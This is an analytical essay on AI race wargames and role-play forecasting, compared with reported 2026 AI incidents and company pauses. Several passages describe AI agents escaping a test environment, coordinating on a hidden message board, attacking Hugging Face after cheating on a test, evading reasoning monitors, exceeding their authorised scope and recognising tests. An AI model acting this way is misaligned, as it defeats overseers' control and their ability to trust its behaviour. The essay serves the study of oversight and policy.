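Let W and L both be 1. If the nearest rival is far behind and q is 0.9, the team deploys only if it thinks the chance of misalignment is below 5%. If a rival is close and q is 0.2, it deploys at anything below 40%. A team that believes there is a 20% chance of misalignment after a warning would therefore stop in the first situation and go ahead in the second. An observer who sees it go ahead can't tell whether it took the warning seriously but feared its rival, or didn't believe the warning. Better tests would help if the team doubts the warning, but if it already believes the warning, something has to be done about the rival.

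### A design that could tell them apart

The organisers would need to vary the clarity of the warning and the closeness of the race independently. Half the groups might read that a safety test gave an odd result which two engineers interpret differently. The other half would read that the AI had copied itself to an outside server and hidden the logs, and that three independent teams had confirmed it. In each half, some groups would have a rival one month behind and others a rival two years behind. Everything else, including the facilitator's wording, would stay the same.

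Two further changes would deal with the remaining explanations:

- To test the wish to finish, the organisers could put the decision in the middle of the session and promise every group another hour of play, whether it deploys or waits.
- To test imitation, they could ask some players to do what the real office-holder would do, and others to do what they themselves think right.

RAND already has the materials for the second change. According to Smith and colleagues, some Day After groups play members of the National Security Council, while others draw on their own judgement and experience. All four Robot Insurgency groups played council members. Running the same scenario with participants playing as themselves would show how much of the advice came from the role.

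The warning should also be false in a fair share of the games. If it is always true, players who have heard about earlier sessions will learn to obey it, and the game will measure what they remember about those sessions. The AI 2027 exercise already allows for false alarms, but Robot Insurgency doesn't.

A simpler step would help even without the rest. Just before the decision, each player could privately write down the probability that the AI is misaligned. A player who deploys after writing 3% doubted the warning, but if they wrote 50%, the organisers can ask in the debrief why they deployed anyway. Sentient Futures already hands every player a set of probability cards, so one more card would hardly slow the game down. Being asked might make players more cautious, so some groups should play without the question for comparison.

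The number of games is a bigger obstacle. Suppose 20% of groups wait after a vague warning and 60% wait after a clear one. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting even this very large effect would take about 23 groups per warning type, or 46 in total. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising ran 43 games in almost four years. If clarity matters only when the rival is far behind, as in the model above, the organisers would need roughly 23 groups for each of the four combinations of warning clarity and rival distance, or 92 in total.

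Shorter games would make this manageable. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that decision games, the smallest kind of wargame, take one or two hours, work online without much loss of data quality and are especially useful for collecting data. Each player could answer alone, so 92 observations would take 92 people rather than 92 groups. But players would not have a rival team conferring next door or three hours already spent trying to win. A sensible programme would therefore use decision games to test the effects of clarity and the rival's closeness, and full-length sessions to test the wish to finish.

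The same experiment could include another condition, in which some groups write down before the scenario begins which test result would make them stop. If those groups stopped more often than the others when that result arrived, it would be some evidence for the European officials' request for agreed thresholds. The experiment could also show whether groups find reasons to reinterpret their own thresholds.

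None of the games described so far varied the clarity of a warning while holding the race fixed. The AI Futures Project varied how alarmed one government was, but it did so by assigning players the belief that a warning is supposed to produce. Breakwater, RAND's newer game, is about beliefs about the speed of AI progress, which is closer to varying the race. In Robot Insurgency, the same players face an unclear warning and then a clear one, but the agents have also spread around the world by the second turn, so the danger grows along with the certainty. Every group also plays the two turns in the same order.

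The reruns that Smith and colleagues plan come closest to testing how players treat warnings in a race, because faster attribution would let players check a warning. But as long as nobody plays China, players who stop to check won't fall behind a rival. Adding a second team in another room, with its own AI and the same two hours, would put them under that pressure.

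## Whether role-play can predict real decisions

A controlled experiment could show what makes players act on a warning, but not whether people in power would do the same. The most direct evidence on that question comes from experiments unrelated to AI, in which people acted out real disputes, most of them over pay or business, and researchers compared each group's decision with what had actually happened.

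### Students acting out other people's disputes

Kesten Green, a researcher in New Zealand, ran several of these experiments, building on earlier ones by J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting specialist at the Wharton School. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tested three methods on six real conflicts.

In the role-plays, each participant read a description of one person in the dispute and then of the dispute itself, often with the names changed. The participants met in character and usually had 30 minutes to an hour to settle the matter. The group's decision counted as its forecast. Other people, also mostly students, read the same material and picked the outcome they thought most likely, a method Green calls unaided judgement. Game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, made their own predictions. Everyone chose from the same short list of outcomes.

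Role-play was right 64% of the time, game theorists 37% and unaided judgement 28%, while guessing at random would have scored 27%. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts and dropped one. The percentages of correct forecasts were then:

| Conflict | Random guess | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
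|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker hoping to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company resisting a takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel managers deciding whether to build new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee disputing her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
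| Iraq and Syria, over the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and their managers, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in all eight. But when Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners beforehand how accurate each method would be, the median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

The conflict most like an AI race is the 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria. Syria had built a dam that reduced the flow of the Euphrates, and both armies were massing on the border when Saudi Arabia called the two sides together. The possible outcomes included war, an Iraqi attack on the dam, and Syria releasing more water. In nine of the ten student groups, Syria released the water, as it did in reality. So role-players don't automatically escalate when they represent two hostile states, which makes it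 a little harder to dismiss the frequent escalation in AI games as a general habit of role-players. But this is a single conflict, and neither side stood to win control of the future.

Green also found that several role-plays of the same conflict were more reliable together than separately. The most common result was correct for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. Taking the most common result works when groups make different mistakes, because no single wrong answer is then as common as the right one, but it fails when most groups make the same mistake. In the artists' dispute, only 29% of the groups predicted that the government would give in, and the most common result was a similar but milder outcome. Running that role-play many more times would probably have made the organisers more confident in the wrong answer.

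### Criticisms of the experiments

Green's study was a weak test of game theory. He wrote to 558 game theorists and got usable forecasts from 21, who were unpaid and spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. Ten others declined because they thought game theory didn't suit the problems or the descriptions gave too little information. Green saw no evidence that the participants had built formal models. Other researchers suggested that game theory might suit some conflicts better than others, so he chose three new conflicts of types that game theorists had written about. The game theorists scored 26% on the earlier conflicts and 39% on the new ones, where role-play scored 63%.

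The list of outcomes is more of a problem for role-play than that criticism, which concerns a rival method. Each of Green's eight conflicts came with about four options, and for six of the conflicts somebody compiled the list after it was over. A person who already knows how a dispute ended may find it easy to include the right answer but hard to think of all the wrong ones. The options could also match the real outcome only loosely. When Green asked five people to compare them with what had happened, most thought that no option for the Iraq-Syria dispute described its outcome completely.

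Almost all of this evidence also comes from people who favour the method. Armstrong was the first to use four of the six conflicts in Green's 2002 study, which he then reviewed. In that review, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* (2002), he concluded that biases in the study's design favoured game theory, so role-play's advantage was probably larger than Green had found. In 2005 Green wrote that he couldn't find comparisons by anyone except Armstrong and himself. A replication by a sceptic would be more useful than another by Green or Armstrong.

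The conflict that Green dropped in 2005 is especially relevant to RAND's games. It concerned the board of a drug company and the people who took one of its products. Every player was a board member, and nobody played the consumers. Armstrong argued that it didn't belong in the comparison because the parties never interacted. Game theorists predicted the board's decision 84% of the time and role-players 76%, the only conflict in which role-play came second. In RAND's Day After games, too, the players all sit on one side. One case is thin evidence, but it suggests that much of role-play's advantage comes from having an opponent in the room. (Role-play still did far better than unaided judgement, which was right only 34% of the time.)

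### No finished AI race to check against

These experiments were possible because the researchers knew how each dispute had ended. No country has yet been through a race to superintelligence, so researchers can't compare a role-play of one with a real outcome. The nearest historical comparisons, such as the race to build nuclear weapons, involved a technology that couldn't have goals of its own.

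Avin and colleagues cite this research as evidence that role-play works. They add two conditions from Armstrong, that large changes are coming and that the decision-makers are in conflict. An AI race meets both conditions, but it differs from Green's disputes in other ways. The nurses and their managers had to settle one question in a world that everyone understood, and the exercise ended when they did. In an AI game, each decision changes the situation for the next, and the facilitator has to invent much of that situation.

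A long sequence of decisions is much harder to predict than a single one. If each decision in a game had a 62% chance of matching reality, independently of the others, the chance of four in a row matching would be 0.62⁴, or about 15%, and the chance of eight would be about 2%. These figures apply when someone treats the plot of a particular game as a forecast. They are too low for general claims, such as that the trailing side tends to attack, because a game can differ from reality at some points and still be right about the tendency.

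Organisers could test part of the method anyway. Green wanted more research on conflicts that were still unresolved, and AI provides plenty of small ones, such as whether a company will postpone a product after a bad test result or whether two governments will agree on a text at a scheduled meeting. Several groups could role-play the decision a month early, and the organisers could publish the most common result before the real one was known. A good record on such questions would show that players understand the companies and governments they are imitating. It would be weaker evidence of what those organisations would do with a system more capable than any that exists.

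### Players who don't have the job

Most people who play presidents and chief executives have never held those jobs. Green's experiments suggest that this may matter less than it seems. For the nurses' dispute, he recruited two groups with relevant experience, including union negotiators, managers and professional mediators, and 20 groups of students. Both experienced groups picked the correct outcome, as did 16 of the 20 student groups.

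The experienced groups did take longer than the students, who usually finished within an hour. Neither experienced group had reached an agreement after an hour and a half, and each gave the correct answer only when Green asked what would have happened next. Two groups are too few to show much, but people who negotiate for a living may give way more slowly than people who only imagine doing so.

The students could also draw on common knowledge about pay and bosses, but players in AI games know less about the people who matter most. Avin and colleagues noticed that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about, but knew much less about the priorities of an AI lab's head. Company leaders usually decide whether to deploy, so the most important choice in the game often falls to the players who understand their roles least. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that later players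 portrayed their roles more confidently, which is encouraging only if they were also more accurate. They also saw that players with technical backgrounds concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business focused more on governance and markets. A company in the game may therefore behave quite differently depending on the background of the player running it.

To make role-play a better guide to real decisions, RAND invites officials to play. This covers the government side, but the people who run AI labs would also have to take part, and they might be reluctant to reveal how they would respond to a warning.

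### Players who agree with the organisers

Bias from shared beliefs is harder to fix, because playing more games doesn't help. If the organisers and most of the players think that companies are reckless and alignment is difficult, the results of forty games may all reflect that opinion.

A role can change people's judgement even when their beliefs are similar. Green describes an experiment in which people read identical material about a legal dispute, half as the complainant's lawyer and half as the defendant's. The two groups then gave different estimates of a fair judgement because each had interpreted the material in its own side's favour. The same thing probably happens with alignment warnings. Someone playing a chief executive may sincerely see an odd test result as a glitch, though it would have alarmed them before they took the role. In that case the game reproduces a real pressure,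 not just the players' existing beliefs.

Assigning people the role of lawyer makes them favour their client, but players assigned the role of chief executive still have to decide for themselves how much real chief executives fear misalignment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to design and run AI games, and want players from other parts of the world. It would also help to recruit players who think misalignment is unlikely. If they refused to delay too, the result could not be explained by what worried people think of companies.

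### Facilitators, stakes and speed

In Green's experiments, the forecast was whether the players reached an agreement, so nobody had to decide whether a plan worked. In an AI race game, the facilitator makes that decision, so the players respond to a world that partly reflects the facilitator's opinions. Letting players challenge rulings in the debrief is only a partial remedy, because it comes too late to change the game and players who share the facilitator's assumptions won't object.

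Organisers could measure the facilitator's influence with fairly little effort by writing down the players' actions in one turn and asking five facilitators separately what happened next. If three said that the blockade started a war and two said that it ended without one, the reported frequency of war would mostly reflect who ran each game.

Games also lack real stakes. Some students in Green's role-plays were paid 25 New Zealand dollars to take part, but none had anything to gain from the outcome. Most groups still reached the real decision, so people can imitate a dispute accurately without having money in it. It is more doubtful that they can imitate someone deciding to release a system that might kill everybody, since nobody has felt the fear that would come with that decision. A real executive might be more careful than a player because of the danger, or less careful because of the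 money, so it isn't obvious which way the game would be wrong.

Designers can restore some of the consequences that role-play removes. In December 2024, Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences ran a three-hour AI race game for thirty students and staff, in which one player was an investigative journalist who could expose questionable dealings. A company team that hides a bad test result risks real embarrassment in front of the whole room, though this is a small penalty compared with an actual scandal.

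The pace of the games is a separate problem. Green's groups compressed negotiations into an hour and still did well, although some complained that they needed longer. But an AI game compresses years of events. It leaves out slow processes that might restrain a company, such as lawsuits, resignations and a safety team repeating its objections until someone listens, and others that might push it forward, such as investors losing patience. Longer games would help with some of this. Replaying only the final decision, with a day to make it and new information every hour, might help more.

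### A human playing something cleverer than any human

In the AI 2027 exercise, a person plays a system that is supposed to outthink everyone in the room. The best defence of such games is that they give a lower bound on what the AI could do. If an ordinary person in the AI's seat can deceive the other players, a more capable system should be able to do at least as well. By the same reasoning, a game that the humans win is only weak evidence that they would win in reality, because the AI player may have missed a strategy that a superintelligence would have found.

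A human player's win as the AI sets a lower bound on what a real superintelligence could do only if the player had no unfair help. A facilitator who believes that a superintelligence can hack anything may approve whatever the AI player attempts, so that the AI wins because of the ruling rather than the player's cunning. The AI player also has human motives and knows how people think, while a real system might be much better at hacking and oddly bad at guessing what a frightened minister will do. Wins by persuasion or bargaining are better evidence than wins by technical feats, because the other players judge for themselves whether they are convinced.

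### What zero delays in 43 games can show

The best-known result from Intelligence Rising is that no team about to deploy RTAI held it back over an imminent safety concern. Statistics can say how surprising that would be under different assumptions. If teams delay in a fraction r of games, and the games are independent, the chance of seeing no delays in n games is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest r that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

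r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 43, the upper bound is 0.067. If every game had included the choice and the games were independent, we could say with 95% confidence that teams delay in fewer than about 7% of such games.

But not every game got as far as the choice, and the number that did is unknown. If 35 did, the limit rises only to about 8%, so not knowing the number probably doesn't matter much. The facilitators' memory matters slightly more, because they had written records for only some of the games. If they forgot one delay, the limit would be about 11%.

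The lack of independence could matter a great deal. Three people ran all the games, shared lessons with one another and recruited from overlapping circles. Statisticians handle this by calculating how many independent observations a clustered sample is worth. With m games per facilitator and a correlation ρ between games that share one, 43 games are worth roughly

43 / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With three facilitators, m is about 14 games each. If ρ were 0.2, which is a guess, the 43 games would count as about 12 independent games, and the limit would be about 22%. The true correlation can't be estimated from these data because every game had the same result. In the extreme case, all the games measured the same thing, such as how the rules treat a team that waits, and the 43 games count as one observation.

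Even the 7% would apply only to more games like these, with the same rules, facilitators and sort of player. It isn't an upper limit on the chance that a government or a company would delay. To get from one to the other, a reader has to judge how likely it is that the games resemble reality in this respect. Someone who starts with a 50% expectation that a real developer would delay, and gives the games a 30% chance of being a good guide, should end up at about

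0.3 × 0.07 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.37.

That is a noticeable change, but most of the remaining uncertainty is about the 30%, and running more games of the same kind wouldn't reduce it.

### Language models as players

A language model can play a scenario thousands of times. In Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026), Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini took part in simulated international crises. All three could model their opponents' thinking and showed a grasp of game theory. They also often escalated, and the games usually involved nuclear explosions. The researchers called Claude a "calculating hawk", GPT-5.2 "Jekyll and Hyde" and Gemini a "madman".

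Semafor warned that the results can't be extrapolated to the real world. The scenarios were extreme, and the governments in them often faced a first strike or annihilation, so few peaceful choices may have looked sensible. The researchers also didn't use the most capable versions of the models.

The models' different personalities make it risky to use them in place of people. If an organiser ran the final decision of Intelligence Rising 1,000 times with one model and it never delayed, the formula above would put the upper limit on its chance of delaying at 0.3%. That figure would be very precise, but it would apply only to that model with those instructions, and another company's model might delay half the time.

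Comparing the models with human experts would show whether they are a reasonable substitute, provided that both groups got the same briefing and options. The comparison should cover the spread of answers as well as the average. A model could choose sabotage as often as a group of former officials does and still fail to reproduce an argument between two of them, which may be the most useful part of the session.

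As another test, researchers could have models act out all eight of Green's disputes and see whether they match the students' 62% accuracy. The students didn't recognise the three new disputes, but a model may have read how they ended, or even read Green's paper. Disputes that are still unresolved would be a fairer test.

Models are probably most useful for testing a game before people play it. An organiser could have them play a draft 500 times, then remove the points for winning and have them play it 500 more times. If the models race in the first version and wait in the second, people may well respond to the same incentive, and the organiser can check for this in a few sessions with human players.

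A language model may be a better choice than a person to play the misaligned AI. If the misaligned AI in a real race descends from today's language models, a current model is at least related to the system it represents. It would still be acting, since the organisers would have to tell it which goals to pursue. Governments may also come to rely on models for advice in a crisis, in which case a model's tendency to escalate would be a trait of one of the participants in the real crisis.

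### What the games do to players' beliefs

An AI race game can change what people believe without being good evidence for the new belief. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players came to see transformative AI as a possibility they could discuss openly, and many became humbler about strategic planning after other teams wrecked their plans. The researchers describe these as facilitators' impressions from talking to players during and just after the games.

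They also noticed that players worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first turns and about catastrophe later, and they take this as a sign that the game broadens people's view of AI risk. But the technology tree puts the most dangerous systems at the end, so players would have talked about catastrophe in the last turn whatever they thought of the real danger.

The team has promised a more rigorous evaluation based on surveys and interviews. The preprint by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) lists it as forthcoming from Mani and colleagues, and the journal version, published about four months later, still describes it as under way. It doesn't seem to have been published by October 2026. Mani is presumably Lara Mani, who helped develop the online game, so this study would also come from inside the team.

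Measuring beliefs isn't difficult. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports identical surveys given before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both, the median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI was 70% after the event. That number measures the beliefs of people who went to an event about that book, not the risk itself. A similar number from people leaving a tabletop exercise would also measure only their beliefs, even though the exercise had felt more like experience than like a lecture.

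Role-play can also fail to persuade people when it should. Green describes how managers at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, acted out how their competitors would behave in a new market. They ignored the results, which contradicted their beliefs, and a manager later said the exercise had foretold what happened. This is only an anecdote, and people tend to remember the forecasts that came true. Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool* describes how senior American officers used role-play during the Vietnam War to test the strategy of bombing North Vietnam. Not bombing came out ahead of both limited and full-scale bombing, but the administration ignored the result. That forecast can't be scored, because nobody knows how the war would have gone without the bombing.

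Players can learn from a game if they take away an argument they can check. Someone who loses because a rival stole their model in the last turn can go back to work and ask how well their own company protects its models, and the answer doesn't depend on the game's dice rolls. A player who leaves with only a general feeling that the race will end badly has nothing to check, and four vivid hours may have made that feeling stronger than the reasons for it justify.

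A good evaluation would measure separately whether the game makes players more worried and whether it improves their predictions. It would survey players before the game, immediately afterwards and six months later, and compare them with similar people who had spent the afternoon at a lecture on the same subject. It would ask both groups how worried they were and have them predict events in the following six months, such as whether a particular company will postpone a release or a particular treaty will be signed. If the players became more worried than the lecture audience but predicted no better, the organisers could say that the game persuades people, but not that it helps them predict events.

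## The games compared with events of 2025 and 2026

The last of the 43 Intelligence Rising games took place in July 2024, and RAND ran Robot Insurgency and Cyber Surprise in 2025, so none of the players could have known what would happen in the second half of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused parts of their work several times, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks about AI. These events are a fair check on the players' behavior, at least for the years before anyone has a decisive system.

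### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work separately and without the internet in most of their training and tests. On 12 May one left a note for the others on a server that stores software packages, and agents began to use the server as a message board. In late May an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity and saw agents reaching the internet. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded and crashed the server, security staff opened an incident, closed the hole they knew about, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response didn't realise that the agents had been cooperating.

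By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were online again. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 and 12 July, and the company announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI got an alert about odd activity on 19 July, worked out the next day that the attackers were its own agents, and told the public on 21 July. The agents had also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

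Responses to warnings closely matched those in the games. The Washington players in the AI 2027 exercise shut everything down only after an AI had openly rebelled. OpenAI repaired a server after ambiguous signs in May and June, and changed how it trains models after an unmistakable attack. It now requires software to monitor its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Ministers in RAND's European games had wanted similar thresholds. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses, and still has gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents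 could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

The games are much worse at representing how a warning reaches anyone who can act on it. In Intelligence Rising the facilitator tells the team directly that it can wait, and in RAND's games an expert briefs the cabinet. At OpenAI the evidence had been inside the company for about six weeks when the agents reached Hugging Face. A designer could add this step fairly easily by giving an odd test result to a junior player, who has to decide whether it is worth interrupting the chief executive.

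Anthropic took even longer to notice its own problem. In a letter to the company, the office of U.S. Rep. Casar wrote that, by Anthropic's own account, one of its models first broke into a real system in April and nobody noticed for about three months. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It has since acknowledged that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

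OpenAI's public admission was the warning that worked for its rival Anthropic. Company teams in Intelligence Rising would probably have kept such an incident secret, so the game matches these events poorly on secrecy. OpenAI may have had little choice, though, because Hugging Face had already gone public.

Robot Insurgency partly matches the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In both, the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled, and the victims didn't know at first who was responsible. RAND's players find out after a week of game time, and the real victims found out nine days after the break-in began. But RAND's committee had to guess the AI's goal, while OpenAI could read what its agents had written. Many of the agents had already found the answer to their test by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the test's grader also checked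 their method. A committee trying to work out their strategy would have looked for a much larger goal than a test score. Some agents also refused to join the attack, which can't happen in RAND's script because it has only one, silent enemy.

### The pauses

After the attack, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic described its own measures two weeks later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused again in September, when a model found a way out of an environment that was meant to be sealed, according to the company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay, as UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*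 (2026).

| What stopped | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The attack, and signs that a new model, Astra, had dangerous hacking skills | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Break-ins by its own models during tests | Several weeks, longer for some |
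| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A model in training got online and reached an outside chatbot | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The company wanted more time to meet its safety standards | Announced in late September; a newer version came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next flagship model | No incident, but a stricter safety requirement | At least six weeks, from November to January |

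No team in Intelligence Rising delayed a finished system over an imminent safety concern, whereas there were six real pauses in about five months. Much of this difference comes from the game's two-year turns. The two OpenAI training pauses of known length total 25 days, about 3% of a turn, so a facilitator summarising the turn would record that the company had kept going. The AI 2027 exercise has rounds of perhaps three months, so Anthropic's six-week pause would take up about half of one.

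A short pause is also much cheaper, and that could explain the difference without anyone in reality being more cautious than the players. In the earlier model of one team's choice, a company with as much to lose as to gain, and a chance q of still finishing first after a delay, goes ahead when it thinks the chance of misalignment is below

(1 − q) / 2.

If two weeks of waiting leave it a 98% chance of finishing first, it will pause for any risk above 1%. If two years leave it a 10% chance, it will go ahead at anything below 45%. A company that puts the risk at 20% would therefore take the two-week pause and refuse the two-year one. (The percentages are invented.)

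Intelligence Rising has no way to represent useful repairs made during a pause as short as OpenAI's, which lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of its own agents to break out of its research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched the weaknesses and now trains its most advanced models offline.

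Neither company paused in response to a pause by the other. Anthropic paused in the summer because of its own incidents, which it found after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. When Amodei announced the winter delay, OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed people, rather than by pausing OpenAI's own training. Both companies also kept smaller research going.

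OpenAI still felt pressure to keep up. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described "an incredible feeling of urgency to advance" while explaining why the company had slowed down. He also wanted to prepare for the same kind of development happening elsewhere. OpenAI's motives closely resembled those behind the racing in the games, but its behaviour did so only partly.

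### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the nearest real equivalent to the choice that facilitators offered in Intelligence Rising. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the decision as part of a broader push within the industry to slow down. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI had a more advanced model nearly ready and received evidence that it might misbehave. Its decision to wait is a poor match with the games.

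The wait was short, and OpenAI lost little ground in the race. About seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model it had released that it rated "High" for AI self-improvement on its own scale of dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was about as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra on most tests, but it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

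Those signs weaken the evidence a company gets from waiting. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that an older model had tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of specially designed tests, while Astra never did. The difference is impressive if Astra treated the tests as real, but if it recognised them, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere. The person playing the AI in the AI 2027 exercise can exploit this problem, but a team in Intelligence Rising never faces it.

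### Anthropic withdraws its promise

Anthropic used to promise to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control it. It removed the commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

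This closely matches the reasoning of players who refused to wait because a rival was near. It also resembles the games in which early action on safety faded as the race went on. However, the company teams that broke their word in Intelligence Rising usually did so secretly, while Anthropic changed its policy in public.

The February change was a poor guide to the rest of the year, because Anthropic went on to pause evaluations, training environments and the start of a flagship model without any promise requiring it to. The old pledge could have obliged the company to stop for as long as it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The pauses it chose were limited in scope, and most ended within weeks. A company can sincerely want to make limited pauses while being unwilling to commit to an open-ended one. Amodei said the winter delay would continue past January if he wasn't satisfied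 with progress on security. Extending it would be a harder test of the company's willingness to pause than anything in 2026.

### Whether anyone has reached the last step

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the model's launch in September that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. AGI is one of the two kinds of RTAI that end a game of Intelligence Rising. If OpenAI has reached AGI as the game defines it, the company has already faced the game's final choice. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release for some weeks, then launched the model two days after announcing that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability.

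But an RTAI system in the game transforms society and gives its owner victory. Nobody behaved as if the race had ended. OpenAI released a successor to Astra within eleven weeks, and Anthropic was still planning its next flagship. The AI 2027 exercise doesn't begin until April 2027. The finding that no team waited is about a point companies haven't reached, so the pauses of 2026 neither refute nor confirm it.

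These events raise doubts about where Intelligence Rising puts the danger, because its safety check comes when a team deploys. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so delaying deployment wouldn't have stopped them. By November, staff at both companies were saying that some unreleased models had become harder to control, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). They were debating whether to keep future models inside the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones. Anthropic said that keeping a system in-house doesn't remove the risk. The AI 2027 exercise represents this risk better, since its AI can act against people from the first round.

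### Governments that left it to the companies

Government teams in Intelligence Rising usually reacted late, and the American government did much the same in 2026. In August, officials learned of OpenAI's safety decision to delay Astra because the company had, in a White House official's words, "voluntarily informed the administration".

On 29 September, two months after the attack became public, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported it as a promise to "self-police". Trump had also said that month he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

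The games closely matched the real outcome but only partly matched its cause. Many government players acted slowly because they lacked ideas or had no actions to spare, while Trump's stated reason for holding back was to stay competitive in the AI race.

The companies were asking for more regulation than the government offered. Amodei's November essay called for a federal law with mandatory testing and a regulator able to block a dangerous release. Anthropic had listed on the stock market eleven days before the essay, so its motives are as hard to read as those of the companies that championed safety in the games. But Anthropic accepted a delay at the same time, whereas the players mostly just talked.

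### Washington and Beijing

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players wanted a private channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments announced one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that talks between the two governments would start by November. Both official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), include a channel for incidents, which Washington calls "SI incidents" and Beijing calls "AI incidents".

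Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. This closely matches what RAND's players asked for, and it came before an emergency forced it.

The September agreement commits each side to talk and to report serious incidents, so a country gives up very little by keeping it. It is less certain that either side would report an incident that embarrassed its own leading company. The agreements in Intelligence Rising, by contrast, were meant to slow the race or share its prize, and they usually broke down when somebody cheated.

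The public dealings between the two countries look little like the cyberattacks and wars in the games. But players usually attacked when they learned that a rival was close to RTAI, and no government has said that it is close. Espionage and sabotage are hard to compare because successful operations stay secret. Anthropic seems to expect theft, since it now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal.

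The two governments didn't agree to a pause. In the AI Futures Project's two games with one government changed, a pause held only when Washington was the alarmed side. Judging by those games, a pause was unlikely in 2026 under a president who saw guardrails as a threat to American leadership. The match is close but not very informative, because almost any other account of the rivalry would have led to the same expectation.
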